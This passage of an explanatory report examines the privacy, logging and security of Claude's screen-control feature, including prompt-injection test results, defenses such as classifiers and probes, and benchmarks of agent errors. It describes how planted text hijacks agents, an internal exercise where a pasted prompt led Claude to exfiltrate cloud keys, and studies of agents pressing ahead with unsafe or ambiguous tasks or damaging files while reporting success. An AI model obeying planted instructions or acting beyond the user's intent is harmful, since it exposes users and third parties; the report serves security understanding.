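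The rules for subscribers are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers conversations in general and doesn't mention screenshots. If a screenshot counts as part of the conversation, which seems likely, these periods apply:

| Situation | How long Anthropic may keep the data |
|---|---|
| The user deletes the conversation | Up to 30 days on the back end |
| The user allows training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
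| Anthropic's systems flag a breach of its usage policy | Up to 2 years for the conversation, 7 years for the safety scores |
| The user sends feedback | 5 years |

Anthropic may also keep conversations when the law requires it or to resolve a dispute.

The 30-day retention period starts only when a subscriber deletes the conversation. Anthropic gives no date for removing conversations that stay in the history. Its *Updates to our consumer terms* refers to a "30-day data retention period" for people who decline training, which could easily be misread to mean that everything is deleted after a month.

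When Claude is using a browser or the computer, the safety check in Cowork's automatic mode can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a second copy of it in its record of the check. Anthropic doesn't say on that page how long it keeps the record, or whether deleting the task also deletes the copy. Automatic mode is becoming the default on personal plans, so this could affect many people. The check's access to screenshots also suggests that it covers at least some screen control, even though Anthropic doesn't list computer use among the things automatic mode applies to.

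In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models. It told consumers the change didn't affect them, because it already retained their data.

### Whether Anthropic trains on it

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on a subscriber's conversations if the privacy setting "Help improve our AI models" is on. Even if the setting is off, it may use conversations it has flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team.

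Anthropic also stores the entire related conversation when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and may use it for training. On its help page for screen control, the company asks people to use the feedback button when something goes wrong. Someone who reports a wrong click in a medical form could therefore be sending Anthropic the form as well.

Anthropic doesn't say whether "the entire related conversation" includes screenshots from screen control. It says that training data includes any content in the conversation and data collected by its Chrome extension, which is similar to screen control in that it takes screenshots of the tabs Claude is working in. But Anthropic excludes raw content from connectors and from MCP servers, which are programs that give Claude extra tools. In the terminal version of Claude Code, screen control is a built-in MCP server, so its screenshots might fall under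 that exclusion. The safer assumption for users who have training switched on is that Anthropic can train on their screenshots.

Anthropic's privacy pages therefore don't support the claim that it never trains on screenshots. The claim is roughly right for someone who has switched training off, sends no feedback and has no conversations flagged. Switching training off also keeps older conversations out of future training, but it doesn't remove them from models Anthropic has already trained or is training at the time.

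Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company separates a conversation from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data before training on it. Removing the account's email address doesn't remove a name that appears in a screenshot, so protecting that name depends largely on the filtering. The page doesn't report how well the filters work on text inside images.

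### The bank letter, the colleague and the login code

The three items in the Mail screenshot carry different risks. The bank letter belongs to the user, who chose to turn on screen control and can delete the conversation or refuse to have it used for training. Exposing the letter may still be unwise, but the user both bears that risk and controls it.

The colleague who wrote about the operation has no such control. They may not know that Claude is on that Mac, and the privacy settings belong to the user's account. A user who approves Mail makes this decision for everyone who has written to them. If the user is a doctor, a lawyer or a manager handling complaints, approving Mail might breach a duty of confidence, even if nobody at Anthropic looks at the screenshot.

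Anthropic says it encourages users "not to use our products and services to process personal data," which is hard to reconcile with a product that reads email. The company also has a separate Non-User Privacy Policy, but a colleague would have to learn that their message had appeared in a screenshot before the policy could help them.

The login code is the most sensitive of the three, but only for the few minutes before it expires. The main danger is that an attacker might redirect Claude while the code still works. Passwords, recovery keys and access keys for online services stay valid until someone changes them. Most password fields show only dots, but a password is readable if the user has clicked "show" or keeps it in a note. Even if a secret is visible for only a second, a screenshot of it could stay on Anthropic's servers for weeks or longer.

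Claude takes screenshots when the task calls for them, so the user may not know that one shows a password. If Claude types the password itself, which it is trained not to do, the password also becomes part of the session as text. In either case, changing the password is safer than relying on deleting the conversation.

### From the user's computer to the cloud

In March 2026, Cowork ran its tasks on the user's computer and kept the user's folders and the task history there. The model did not run on the Mac, however, so screenshots and the contents of any file Claude read had to go to Anthropic for processing.

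On 6 October, Anthropic removed the "Only on your computer" option from personal plans. It now runs sessions on its servers and saves them to the user's account. The user's folders stay on the Mac. When a task needs a file from one of them, Claude fetches a copy through the desktop app, and Anthropic states that the file is processed on its servers "rather than staying on your computer." Anthropic deletes the copy when the user deletes the session.

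Each session has its own temporary environment there, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Anthropic says in its architecture overview that it keeps these machines separate from the ones it uses to train models. This makes an accidental leak less likely, but Anthropic may still train on the conversation if the privacy setting allows it. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* adds that finished files are saved, while working files that Claude doesn't hand over are not kept after the session.

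The move changed less for screenshots than for files, since screenshots already went to Anthropic before October. It matters more for the Cowork history. In March, someone generally needed access to the Mac to read it. Now it is in an account that the owner, or anyone who steals the login, can open from any browser or phone.

People who want the record to stay on their own machine can use Claude Code in the desktop app, which Anthropic recommends for this purpose. It runs tasks and keeps their history locally, but the screenshots still have to be sent to the model.

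### What Claude remembers

Claude can also carry what it learns in one task into later ones through what Anthropic calls memory, a set of written notes on individual topics that Claude updates as it works. Since 25 August 2026, Cowork tasks in the cloud have shared this memory with ordinary chats. Tasks that run locally don't use it, so the October move also brought memory to people who had kept Cowork on their own computers.

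Memory is on by default on personal plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists what Claude may keep, including the user's role, projects and working style, and "the people and places in your work and life." Claude could therefore come across a colleague during a task and keep a note about them after the task ends.

By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health, race, religion, politics and gender identity, but users can choose to include them. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. Anthropic's examples of what Claude never saves don't include passwords, though the list may not be complete.

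Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the notes Claude made from it. Someone who deletes a task because it exposed too much also has to check the memory page and delete the notes there. Users can turn memory off for a single task, but only before they send the first message, when they may not yet know what Claude will see.

Anthropic is stricter about bank accounts that users link through its Personal Finance feature. Once Claude has used a linked account in a chat, it is designed to save nothing from that chat to memory. Anthropic describes no equivalent rule for bank information that Claude sees on the screen. Claude should not save an account number it sees there, but it might still save the fact that the user is behind on a loan.

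### Who clicked?

When Claude controls the screen, it acts through the user's apps and accounts, even if it doesn't use the pointer or keyboard. If it sends an email from Mail, the message comes from the user's address and appears in their Sent folder. If it changes a figure in a shared spreadsheet, the edit history shows the user's name. Ordinary logs may therefore not distinguish Claude's actions from the user's.

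Knowing who acted matters most when something has gone wrong. An employer investigating a leaked client list would want to know whether the employee sent it, Claude sent it by mistake, or an attacker redirected Claude. All three could leave the same entry in the mail server's log. Security software on the Mac might not help either, since it would record Finder deleting a file no matter who clicked.

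In March, Anthropic's business records didn't cover Cowork. The company has since added two kinds of logging. Enterprise customers can use the Compliance API to retrieve records for audits and legal cases. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, these records now include prompts, responses and Claude's use of tools in both products. Team and Enterprise customers can also have a stream of events sent to their monitoring software through OpenTelemetry, a common standard.

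| | Compliance API | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Yes | Off by default |
| Claude's use of tools | Yes, with the details | Yes, but details are off by default |
| Whether the user approved an action | Not listed | Yes |
| Screenshots | Left out | Not mentioned |

These logs would be of limited use for reviewing screen control. For sessions on a user's machine, the Compliance API replaces each image with a short placeholder, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. A reviewer might learn that Claude clicked at a certain point on the screen but not which button was there. The transcript covers what Claude received and returned, and "not what occurred on the device." It can still help, because Claude's messages may explain what it was trying to do, and a reviewer can compare the transcript's times with those in the mail server's log.

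The transcripts are also a privacy risk. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in them, and it keeps transcripts from local sessions for six years by default. If Claude reads out or types a password, the password may remain in the transcript even though the screenshot is gone.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that OpenTelemetry events can show whether the user approved an action or Claude took it under an existing permission. That helps with attribution, but for screen control the approval may cover a whole app for a whole session rather than a specific click, such as one that sends an email. According to Anthropic's technical reference, Cowork's event stream excludes Claude Code sessions in the desktop app, including those that Dispatch starts.

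Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether business customers have screen control yet. The company describes a gradual release on its page about using Cowork across devices, and says it works only in the merged version of Cowork and chat. Enterprise reviewers have to retrieve those conversations through the part of the Compliance API that handles chats. When Claude moves such a chat to the cloud, the OpenTelemetry events contain only metadata, such as a tool's name and whether it succeeded.

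Pro and Max subscribers, who got screen control first, have neither kind of logging. Employers also lack both when staff use personal subscriptions at work, because Anthropic captures local sessions for the Compliance API only while people are signed in with their Enterprise accounts. If Claude emails a client list from such an employee's Mac, the company's mail log will show the employee's name, and any record of Claude's part will be in the employee's private account.

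## Tests of whether hidden instructions can take over Claude

An outsider who uses prompt injection to take over Claude on someone else's Mac doesn't need a password or a flaw in macOS. Claude already has the use of the owner's accounts and approved apps, so if it obeys the planted text, the attacker has the use of them too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the attacker doesn't even have to choose a victim, because one email can go to a thousand inboxes. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, tests and safety.)

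Anthropic has measured how often these prompt injections succeed. In its tests of screen control, Claude resisted them poorly just before the March 2026 launch and very well by September, but neither set of results is easy to apply to a personal Mac.

### Why Claude can take text for a command

Ordinary software separates commands from content, so a calendar app can display a sentence about canceling a meeting without canceling anything. Claude receives the user's request and the screenshots in one long input and chooses its next action based on all of it. In the developer version of computer use, Anthropic has the software label each screenshot as the result of an action, which indicates that the words in it aren't a message from the user. But the label is only one part of the input, and Claude can still mistake those words for the user's instructions.

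Claude can't ignore every instruction on the screen, because it needs to follow some of them. For example, an installation window may have an instruction to click Continue, and a form may specify the order for entering a date. The user may also have told Claude to do whatever a colleague requests in an email. Attackers write their instructions to look like these legitimate ones.

The tidying task in Finder and Mail met Anthropic's two conditions for a successful attack, because Claude had untrusted text to read and a way to do harm. On its safety page, Anthropic first says both conditions "must be true" and then says that attacks become "more difficult" if one is missing. The second, more cautious statement is more accurate. If Claude could read but not act, planted text could still lead it to give the user a false summary. If Claude read only documents from trusted colleagues, one of them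 could still unknowingly forward a document with planted text.

Screen control tends to meet both conditions. Anthropic classes screenshots as a tool for reading and clicks as a tool for acting, and Claude can't do much on a screen without both. With a connector, a user might let Claude read mail but not send it, whereas full control of the Mail app allows both.

An attack can also continue after the task ends. Anthropic warns that planted text may end up in Claude's memory or in a working folder, where Claude reads it again at the start of later sessions. The harm might then come weeks after the email, during an unrelated task.

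### What the defenses can miss

As the most basic defense, Anthropic rewards Claude during training for recognizing and refusing malicious instructions, including ones that look urgent or official. But an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works.

Anthropic also uses classifiers, which are separate models that scan what Claude reads. In the developer version, when a classifier flags a screenshot, it steers Claude to check with the user whether the instruction really came from them. Anthropic concedes that this won't suit tasks with no human in the loop. That includes many Dispatch tasks, since the user may not be available to answer.

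Anthropic's scanner has to catch attacks without raising too many false alarms. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its new safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic than the old ones. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.6, however, attacks got through in about three of 389 scenarios with the new safeguards, compared with one with the old. The difference is tiny and may be chance, but safeguards that raise fewer alarms would be expected to miss more attacks.

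Anthropic said at launch that for screen control it also scans the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes its input. The hope is that a hostile instruction leaves a recognizable pattern in those numbers even when the attacker has disguised the wording. In later system cards, Anthropic reports on "probes" that inspect what Claude has just read before it acts, probably the same or a similar method. A new kind of attack may not produce a pattern that the probes recognize.

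Requiring approval for new apps is a different kind of barrier because the prompt appears even if nobody has detected the attack. If a message in Mail redirects Claude to a password manager the user hasn't approved, the user sees a prompt. But this can't prevent harm inside an app the user has already approved, and it depends on the user finding the request odd. Someone who has asked Claude to file some invoices would probably expect it to need Finder, so they might not notice if the request came from an attacker.

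Automatic mode adds a safety check on Claude's actions. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic argues that an attack would have to get past both this check and the probes, but it is unclear how far the check covers clicks on the desktop.

### Attack rates before and after the launch

When screen control came out, the newest Claude models were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026. Anthropic tested them with Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan. Claude worked on a simulated desktop, and Shade planted instructions where Claude would find them. Shade could refine its attack over up to 200 attempts at each goal.

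The February results below are from Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.6, and the other four rows are from the September card for Fable 5.1. All the models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Single attempts that succeeded, without safeguards | Single attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts, without safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts, with safeguards |
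|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 9.7% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

For someone using Opus 4.6 in March, the safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt roughly in half, to 9.7%. An attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in more than half the scenarios. Anthropic had published these numbers a month before it launched screen control, but in the launch post it said only that its safeguards "minimize risk," which makes them sound more effective than these results show.

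The one-in-ten success rate probably overstates how often a hostile email would have taken over a Mac. Anthropic notes that Shade had optimized its attacks against Claude, that Claude could always find the planted text, and that the scenarios were simpler than real work. It reasonably expects lower rates in real use but doesn't estimate how much lower.

The test is also small, with 14 scenarios according to the September card, and the February percentages fit the same number. This explains the odd result for Sonnet 4.6, which did worse over 200 attempts with the safeguards on. The gap between 42.9% and 50.0% is one scenario, which is weak evidence about whether the safeguards helped. Fable 5.1's result, two broken scenarios out of 14, is just as imprecise. If the 14 were a random sample of possible situations, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

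Claude did far better in the browser. In February, with the new safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's browser test succeeded in 0.08% of attempts and 0.77% of scenarios. That attacker had only ten attempts per scenario and used different methods, so the browser isn't necessarily a hundred times safer. Screen control was also the weakest area in a later benchmark from Gray Swan, which allows attackers up to 15 attempts per scenario. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of the screen-control cases, 0.3% of the coding cases and none of the cases involving other tools. Anthropic's order of preference, which puts the screen last, therefore makes sense for security as well as speed.

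### How far to trust the low numbers

Only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. For Opus 5 it was five, all in one scenario. These are striking improvements on February, and some of the gain is surely real. Fable 5.1 also had the lowest overall rate of any model Anthropic reported on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, at 1.0% after 15 attempts. Most models from other companies scored between 24% and 53%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%. (Anthropic has since released a successor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

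But attack success rates near zero have twice jumped when Gray Swan built a better attacker. On the original computer-use test, no attack worked against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The test could no longer distinguish between strong models, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version. With that version, the single-attempt success rate without safeguards rose from zero to 28.0%.

The same thing happened with coding. In February, Opus 4.6 had a perfect score, with no successful attacks at all. By September, Gray Swan had trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published the old and new results together:

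| Model, coding test without safeguards | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% | 90.93% |

The models were the same in both columns. Anthropic calls the new attacker a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it was later scored on. Still, the jump shows how much a low rate can depend on the attacker. The September card doesn't test screen control against a comparable new attacker, so the 0.07% for Fable 5.1 may be low partly because the attacker is outdated.

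In the coding test, Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. If it did the same for screen control, the results may understate the risk, because a serious attacker would tune attacks to the current model.

Even changes to the scenarios can affect a score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two reports, Gray Swan and Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results and began testing with a fallback that sends some requests to older models.

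When Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity or biology stop a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. This happened to about 10% of requests in the screen-control test, and one of the two successful attacks came through the older model, Opus 4.8. Someone who picks the newest model for its resistance to attack may therefore have an older model handling some steps.

The safeguards added little in the same test. Fable 5.1's rate stayed at 0.07% with the probes on, though with only two successful attacks there was little room to lower it. The safeguards helped more against the stronger coding attacker, cutting the rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but that attacker still eventually succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

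Academic researchers have also found that desktop agents are vulnerable. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) describes a test environment that combines websites with a computer's operating system, so an attack can begin on a web page and do its damage on the machine. This is closer to the situation on a Mac than a browser-only test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's Operator were among the vulnerable agents, and none of the four added defenses the researchers tried gave sufficient protection.

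Those models are old now, so the results don't show how Fable 5.1 would do. The agents of 2025 were clumsy at operating computers, yet *RedTeamCUA* reports that some attacks caused actual harm. Others probably failed because the agents were clumsy. A newer model is less likely to obey a planted instruction, but if it does, it is more likely to succeed in carrying it out.

### What 0.1% adds up to

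Anthropic also reported that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, and about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In the February card, Anthropic describes that benchmark as a test of tool use, so the result doesn't measure screen control. It still illustrates how repeated attempts raise the chance of success.

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and doesn't depend on the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.999. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.905. That leaves a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeds:

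1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The measured figure is lower, but rounding could explain all of the difference. "Roughly 0.1%" might be 0.06% rounded up, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 5.8% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent either. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and breaking an easy one repeatedly doesn't increase the number of scenarios broken. If 19 of 20 scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt on the other had a 2% chance of success, the average success rate per attempt would still be 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would have an 87% chance of having broken the weak one and no chance of having broken the rest, for an average of 4.3% across all 20.

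The screen-control results show this clustering. Without safeguards, 2.5% of attempts on Fable 5 succeeded, all of them in six of the 14 scenarios. If the chance had been the same in every scenario, 200 attempts on any one of them would almost certainly have included a success.

An attacker who learns from failures makes better attempts over time, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. It is unclear how much the attackers in the Opus 4.7 test learned this way. Anthropic calls the attempts "adaptive", but it said in its February card that Gray Swan drew the benchmark's attacks from a pool that had already worked on several models.

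A person's risk over a year depends first on how many hostile messages Claude reads, so neither 9.5% nor 5–6% measures it. That number could be none for someone who uses Claude only in Keynote and dozens for someone who lets it sort a public inbox. If Claude read three such messages in a year and each worked as often as Shade's attacks on Opus 4.6 with safeguards, the chance of at least one success would be 26%. At Fable 5.1's rate, it would be 0.2%. The figure of three messages is invented, and most real attackers would be less skilled than Shade, so these results only show how much the yearly risk changes with the assumptions.

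Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can send the same email to many agents at almost no cost. An email that works 0.07% of the time and reaches 10,000 agents would take over about seven of them. In practice, most emails would probably fool no agents and a few might fool many, because many of the agents would be running the same model with the same defenses.

### The employee who ran the prompt

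In February 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled security exercise on its own staff. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like a normal request from a colleague to run a task, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read a file of login keys for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

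That rate is far higher than any in the screen-control table because the malicious instruction came from the user. Anthropic's defenses in the model mostly look for a conflict between what the user wants and the instructions in other text. There was no such conflict here, and if Claude had checked whether the instruction came from the user, it would have found that it did. Anthropic observes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

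The published benchmarks leave this case out. In its system card for Opus 4.6, from the same month as the exercise, Anthropic said it had stopped reporting the part of Gray Swan's older benchmark in which the user supplies the malicious instruction. It reasoned that this part was about malicious users, whereas in prompt injection a third party hijacks an innocent user. The employee's case fits neither description well, because an innocent user supplied the malicious prompt.

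The 24 in 25 result measures how reliably one prompt worked in Claude Code once someone had run it, not how many employees would have fallen for the email. The test also involved files and commands rather than the screen. But the weakness depends little on the tool. People often share useful prompts, and a Cowork user who copies a long one from a forum may not read every line. If it needs Finder and Mail, the requests for approval will seem natural because the user wants the task to run.

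Anthropic concluded that only limits on Claude's environment would have stopped the theft, namely blocking the outgoing message and keeping the key file out of Claude's reach. Screen control on a Mac has no sandbox to impose those limits. Users can still block Claude from Finder or run it from a separate Mac account that contains no valuable files.

After the exercise, someone posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for colleagues to discuss. A colleague then pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a marker to the thread to detect if any of them picked up the prompt.

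### From a test desktop to a personal Mac

None of these screen-control tests used the product that subscribers have. In September, Anthropic tested Cowork's own software, but only while Claude was working in a browser. In those browser tests, with automatic mode on, none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios. Anthropic tested screen control on simulated desktops, with and without the probes. It doesn't describe testing the models on a Mac with per-app approvals, hidden windows and a user who might refuse permission. Those controls could stop some attacks that succeeded in the tests.

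A personal Mac is riskier than the tests in other ways. A test scenario has one task and one goal for the attacker. A real Mac may have ten years of mail, a browser logged in to the user's accounts and several approved apps, so a successful attacker could steal more and would have more ways to send it out. The user may also keep Claude running for hours on unrelated jobs, and text that Claude reads during one job could affect what it does in the next.

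Anthropic argues that its screen-control tests favor the attacker, because a real attacker wouldn't know exactly how a person has set up Claude and would be more likely to be discovered with each attempt. This is a strong reason to think the 200-attempt figures overstate the risk. The argument is weaker for an attacker who sends one message to each of thousands of people, because none of them would see a suspicious pattern.

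The biggest gap is that the system cards give the chance that an attack succeeds once Claude encounters it, but not how often real users encounter attacks. Even Anthropic might find these hard to count. It says that when an attack has worked, the log of Claude's tool use shows only a successful, authorized request, and nothing afterwards marks it as a theft.

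## Tests of how often Claude makes mistakes at a computer

Claude can do the wrong thing on a Mac even when no attacker is involved, for instance by misreading a label or misunderstanding the request. By March 2026, it completed short computer tasks about as often as people did on the best-known laboratory test. Later models have passed the human score, but in June 2026 the best one tested on longer tasks finished only about a fifth of them. Most of these tests count how many tasks an agent completes, and few measure the harm it does along the way.

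### How OSWorld sets and scores a task

The best-known test is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks, 101 of them involving more than one application, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Developers now mostly report scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version.

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task has three parts: an instruction in ordinary language, a saved copy of a virtual machine with its files and windows already in place, and a script that inspects the machine at the end. For example, if the instruction is to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet, the script might open the saved file and check that the totals are correct. The agent works in much the same loop of screenshots and clicks that Claude uses on a Mac, until it finishes, something crashes or it runs out of steps.

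*Work2Skill* (2026) points out that the published "success rate" is an average of all the scores and that some of the scoring scripts award partial credit. The rate therefore isn't quite the share of tasks completed. An agent that half-finished two partial-credit tasks would get the same result as one that finished one and failed the other.

The scripts also make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, 57 of them from OSWorld. Ten of the 57 OSWorld verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight, the agent had completed the task but the script didn't accept the result, and in two the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

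### From 14.9% to above 85%

When Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, Claude scored 14.9% and the next-best model that worked from the screen, as a person does, scored 7.7%, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. In February, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, its newest models at the March launch, and reported their scores. iClarified (2026) linked the launch to Sonnet 4.6's improvement at computer tasks. The score for Opus 4.8 comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), and the human score and the July figure come from *Desktop-Delta Bench*.

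| | Date of the result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 14.9% |
| People | 2024 | 72.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | 83.5% |
| Best agents from any company | July 2026 | Above 85% |

The first two rows are from the original OSWorld and the rest are from the corrected version, so the comparison is approximate. A test of this size has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 is not meaningful.

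If 17.5% of Sonnet 4.6's failures were scoring errors, its true score would be about 77%. But Dong and colleagues checked only failures, so their work doesn't measure how many successes were scored wrongly. Correcting those would lower the score.

It is unclear how well the scores apply to a personal Mac. OSWorld runs mainly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and its tasks start from tidy, specially prepared files. In Cowork, however, Claude uses the screen only as a last resort. Still, the improvement since 2024 is too large to be a quirk of the test, and a Mac owner should benefit from most of it.

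### What a success rate leaves out

Two agents could both score 80% but fail in different ways. One might stop and report that it can't find the file, while the other might save over the wrong file and report that it has finished. Only the first would be safe to leave unsupervised with someone's tax records.

OSWorld's scripts check whether an agent produced the requested result and aren't designed to distinguish harmless failures from destructive ones. A researcher can then restore the virtual machine from its saved copy, so nothing is permanently lost. On a real computer, the type of failure matters more. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the 2024 launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. A success rate would count both as failures, although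 only the first destroyed anything.

An agent can also pass a test while doing damage. It might put this year's invoices in the right folder but rename last year's, and a script that checks only that folder would pass it. Dong and colleagues warn that a final state can look correct even though the agent broke a condition along the way.

A failure rate of about 15% doesn't mean a 15% chance of harm. Most of the failures may be harmless, since an agent that gives up usually leaves things roughly as they were. But some of the successes may have done damage that nobody looked for.

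### Tests of harm nobody asked for

A few research groups have tried to measure this harm directly. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz et al., 2025) has 150 tasks in the OSWorld environment, covering three dangers: a user who asks for something harmful, a planted instruction, and a model that does something unsafe that nobody wanted. Only the third concerns ordinary mistakes. *OS-Harm* reports that the models tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, "occasionally" took unsafe actions of this kind. Another AI model judged each run from a record of what the agent did. Its verdicts on safety matched those of human reviewers fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement).

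Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*, found many more problems because they designed their tests to expose them. They wrote 90 tasks in which a sensible assistant would pause, because the context made the request a bad idea, the instruction was ambiguous, or the goal was contradictory or impossible. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, went ahead anyway an average of 80.8% of the time. AI judges again did the scoring, and they agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time. Adding cautionary instructions to the prompt lowered the rate but left a substantial risk.

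The 80.8% figure is roughly the chance that an agent from 2025 would miss a reason to stop when a task contained one. All 90 tasks contained such a reason, and most office work doesn't, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude does something reckless in four out of five tasks. The models tested are also older than the ones subscribers got in March 2026, and much older than today's.

Some evidence suggests that the habit lasted. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user who can answer questions, because some of its tasks can't be completed correctly without asking. Opus 4.8 and the other models tested often guessed instead. On a Mac, a model might similarly find two versions of a pitch deck and attach one to the invitation without checking which the user meant. Because this mistake doesn't come from misreading the screen or misclicking, a model that clicks more accurately won't necessarily make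 it less often.

### Fifty steps at 99%

Long tasks are riskier than short ones even if Claude is very reliable at each step. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 50 steps. If the errors are independent and Claude never corrects one, the task succeeds only when all 50 steps go right:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

Claude would complete about 61% of such tasks and fail the other 39%, despite being wrong only once in a hundred steps.

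Neither assumption is quite true. Errors tend to cluster, as successful attacks do, so more tasks finish without errors than the formula predicts, and the tasks that do go wrong contain several errors.

Correcting errors makes a bigger difference. Claude may notice from its next screenshot, for example, that the wrong window has opened. If it caught and repaired half of its errors, the success rate over 50 steps would rise to about 78%, and if it repaired nine in ten, to about 95%. Anthropic observed in 2024 that Claude would correct itself and try again when it hit an obstacle.

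Starting the whole task again after a failure also helps. If each try has a 61% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within two tries is about 85%. But this assumes that someone knows the first try failed, and that the first try left the computer unchanged.

Neither kind of correction reduces the number of mistakes Claude makes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, a 50-step task will contain 0.5 mistakes on average, and a second try adds steps in which it can make new ones. Most mistakes, such as a click that opens the wrong menu, take a few seconds to fix, but some can't be undone.

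There is also evidence that agents check their work poorly. Dong and colleagues sorted the 122 failures they considered genuine by the first decisive error. Bad plans and poor checking outnumbered execution errors, such as clicks on the wrong spot. Agents stopped too early, didn't verify the result, or repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. The audit included several models and mostly web tasks, so it doesn't describe Claude specifically. Still, it suggests that clicking the wrong button is only a small part of the problem.

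### Tasks that take a person an hour or more

The typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0*, has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours, and leading agents need more than 300 steps for each, compared with about 30 in the original. To submit an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a PDF tutorial, use an old reimbursement website, work out the right amount from untidy receipts, and trace the order through email and bank records. Partway through, a new email arrives and changes what the claim should say.

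Opus 4.8 did best and completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 leveled off near 13%. Errors compounding over more steps would produce a drop of about this size. A score of 83.5% over 30 steps corresponds to 99.4% per step, which would give 16% over 300 steps. The close match is partly luck, because the longer tasks are also harder in other ways, but the calculation shows that a good score on short tasks is consistent with a poor one on long tasks.

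The agents handled individual actions well. They went wrong by forgetting conditions the user had set, missing information that arrived during the task, and skipping the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

*OSWorld 2.0* also gives partial credit, and by that measure Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. However, a half-finished job isn't always worth half as much as a finished one. An expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong total may be worse than no claim, since the employee has to find the error or take responsibility for it.

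Anthropic's advice fits these results: it recommends that users start with simple tasks, such as research or organizing, rather than complex workflows with many steps. The newest models have probably improved on Opus 4.8. But long tasks are the most worth handing over, and someone who sends Claude a two-hour job from a phone is relying on the ability with the weakest evidence behind it.

### The 13 tasks behind the "50/50" verdict

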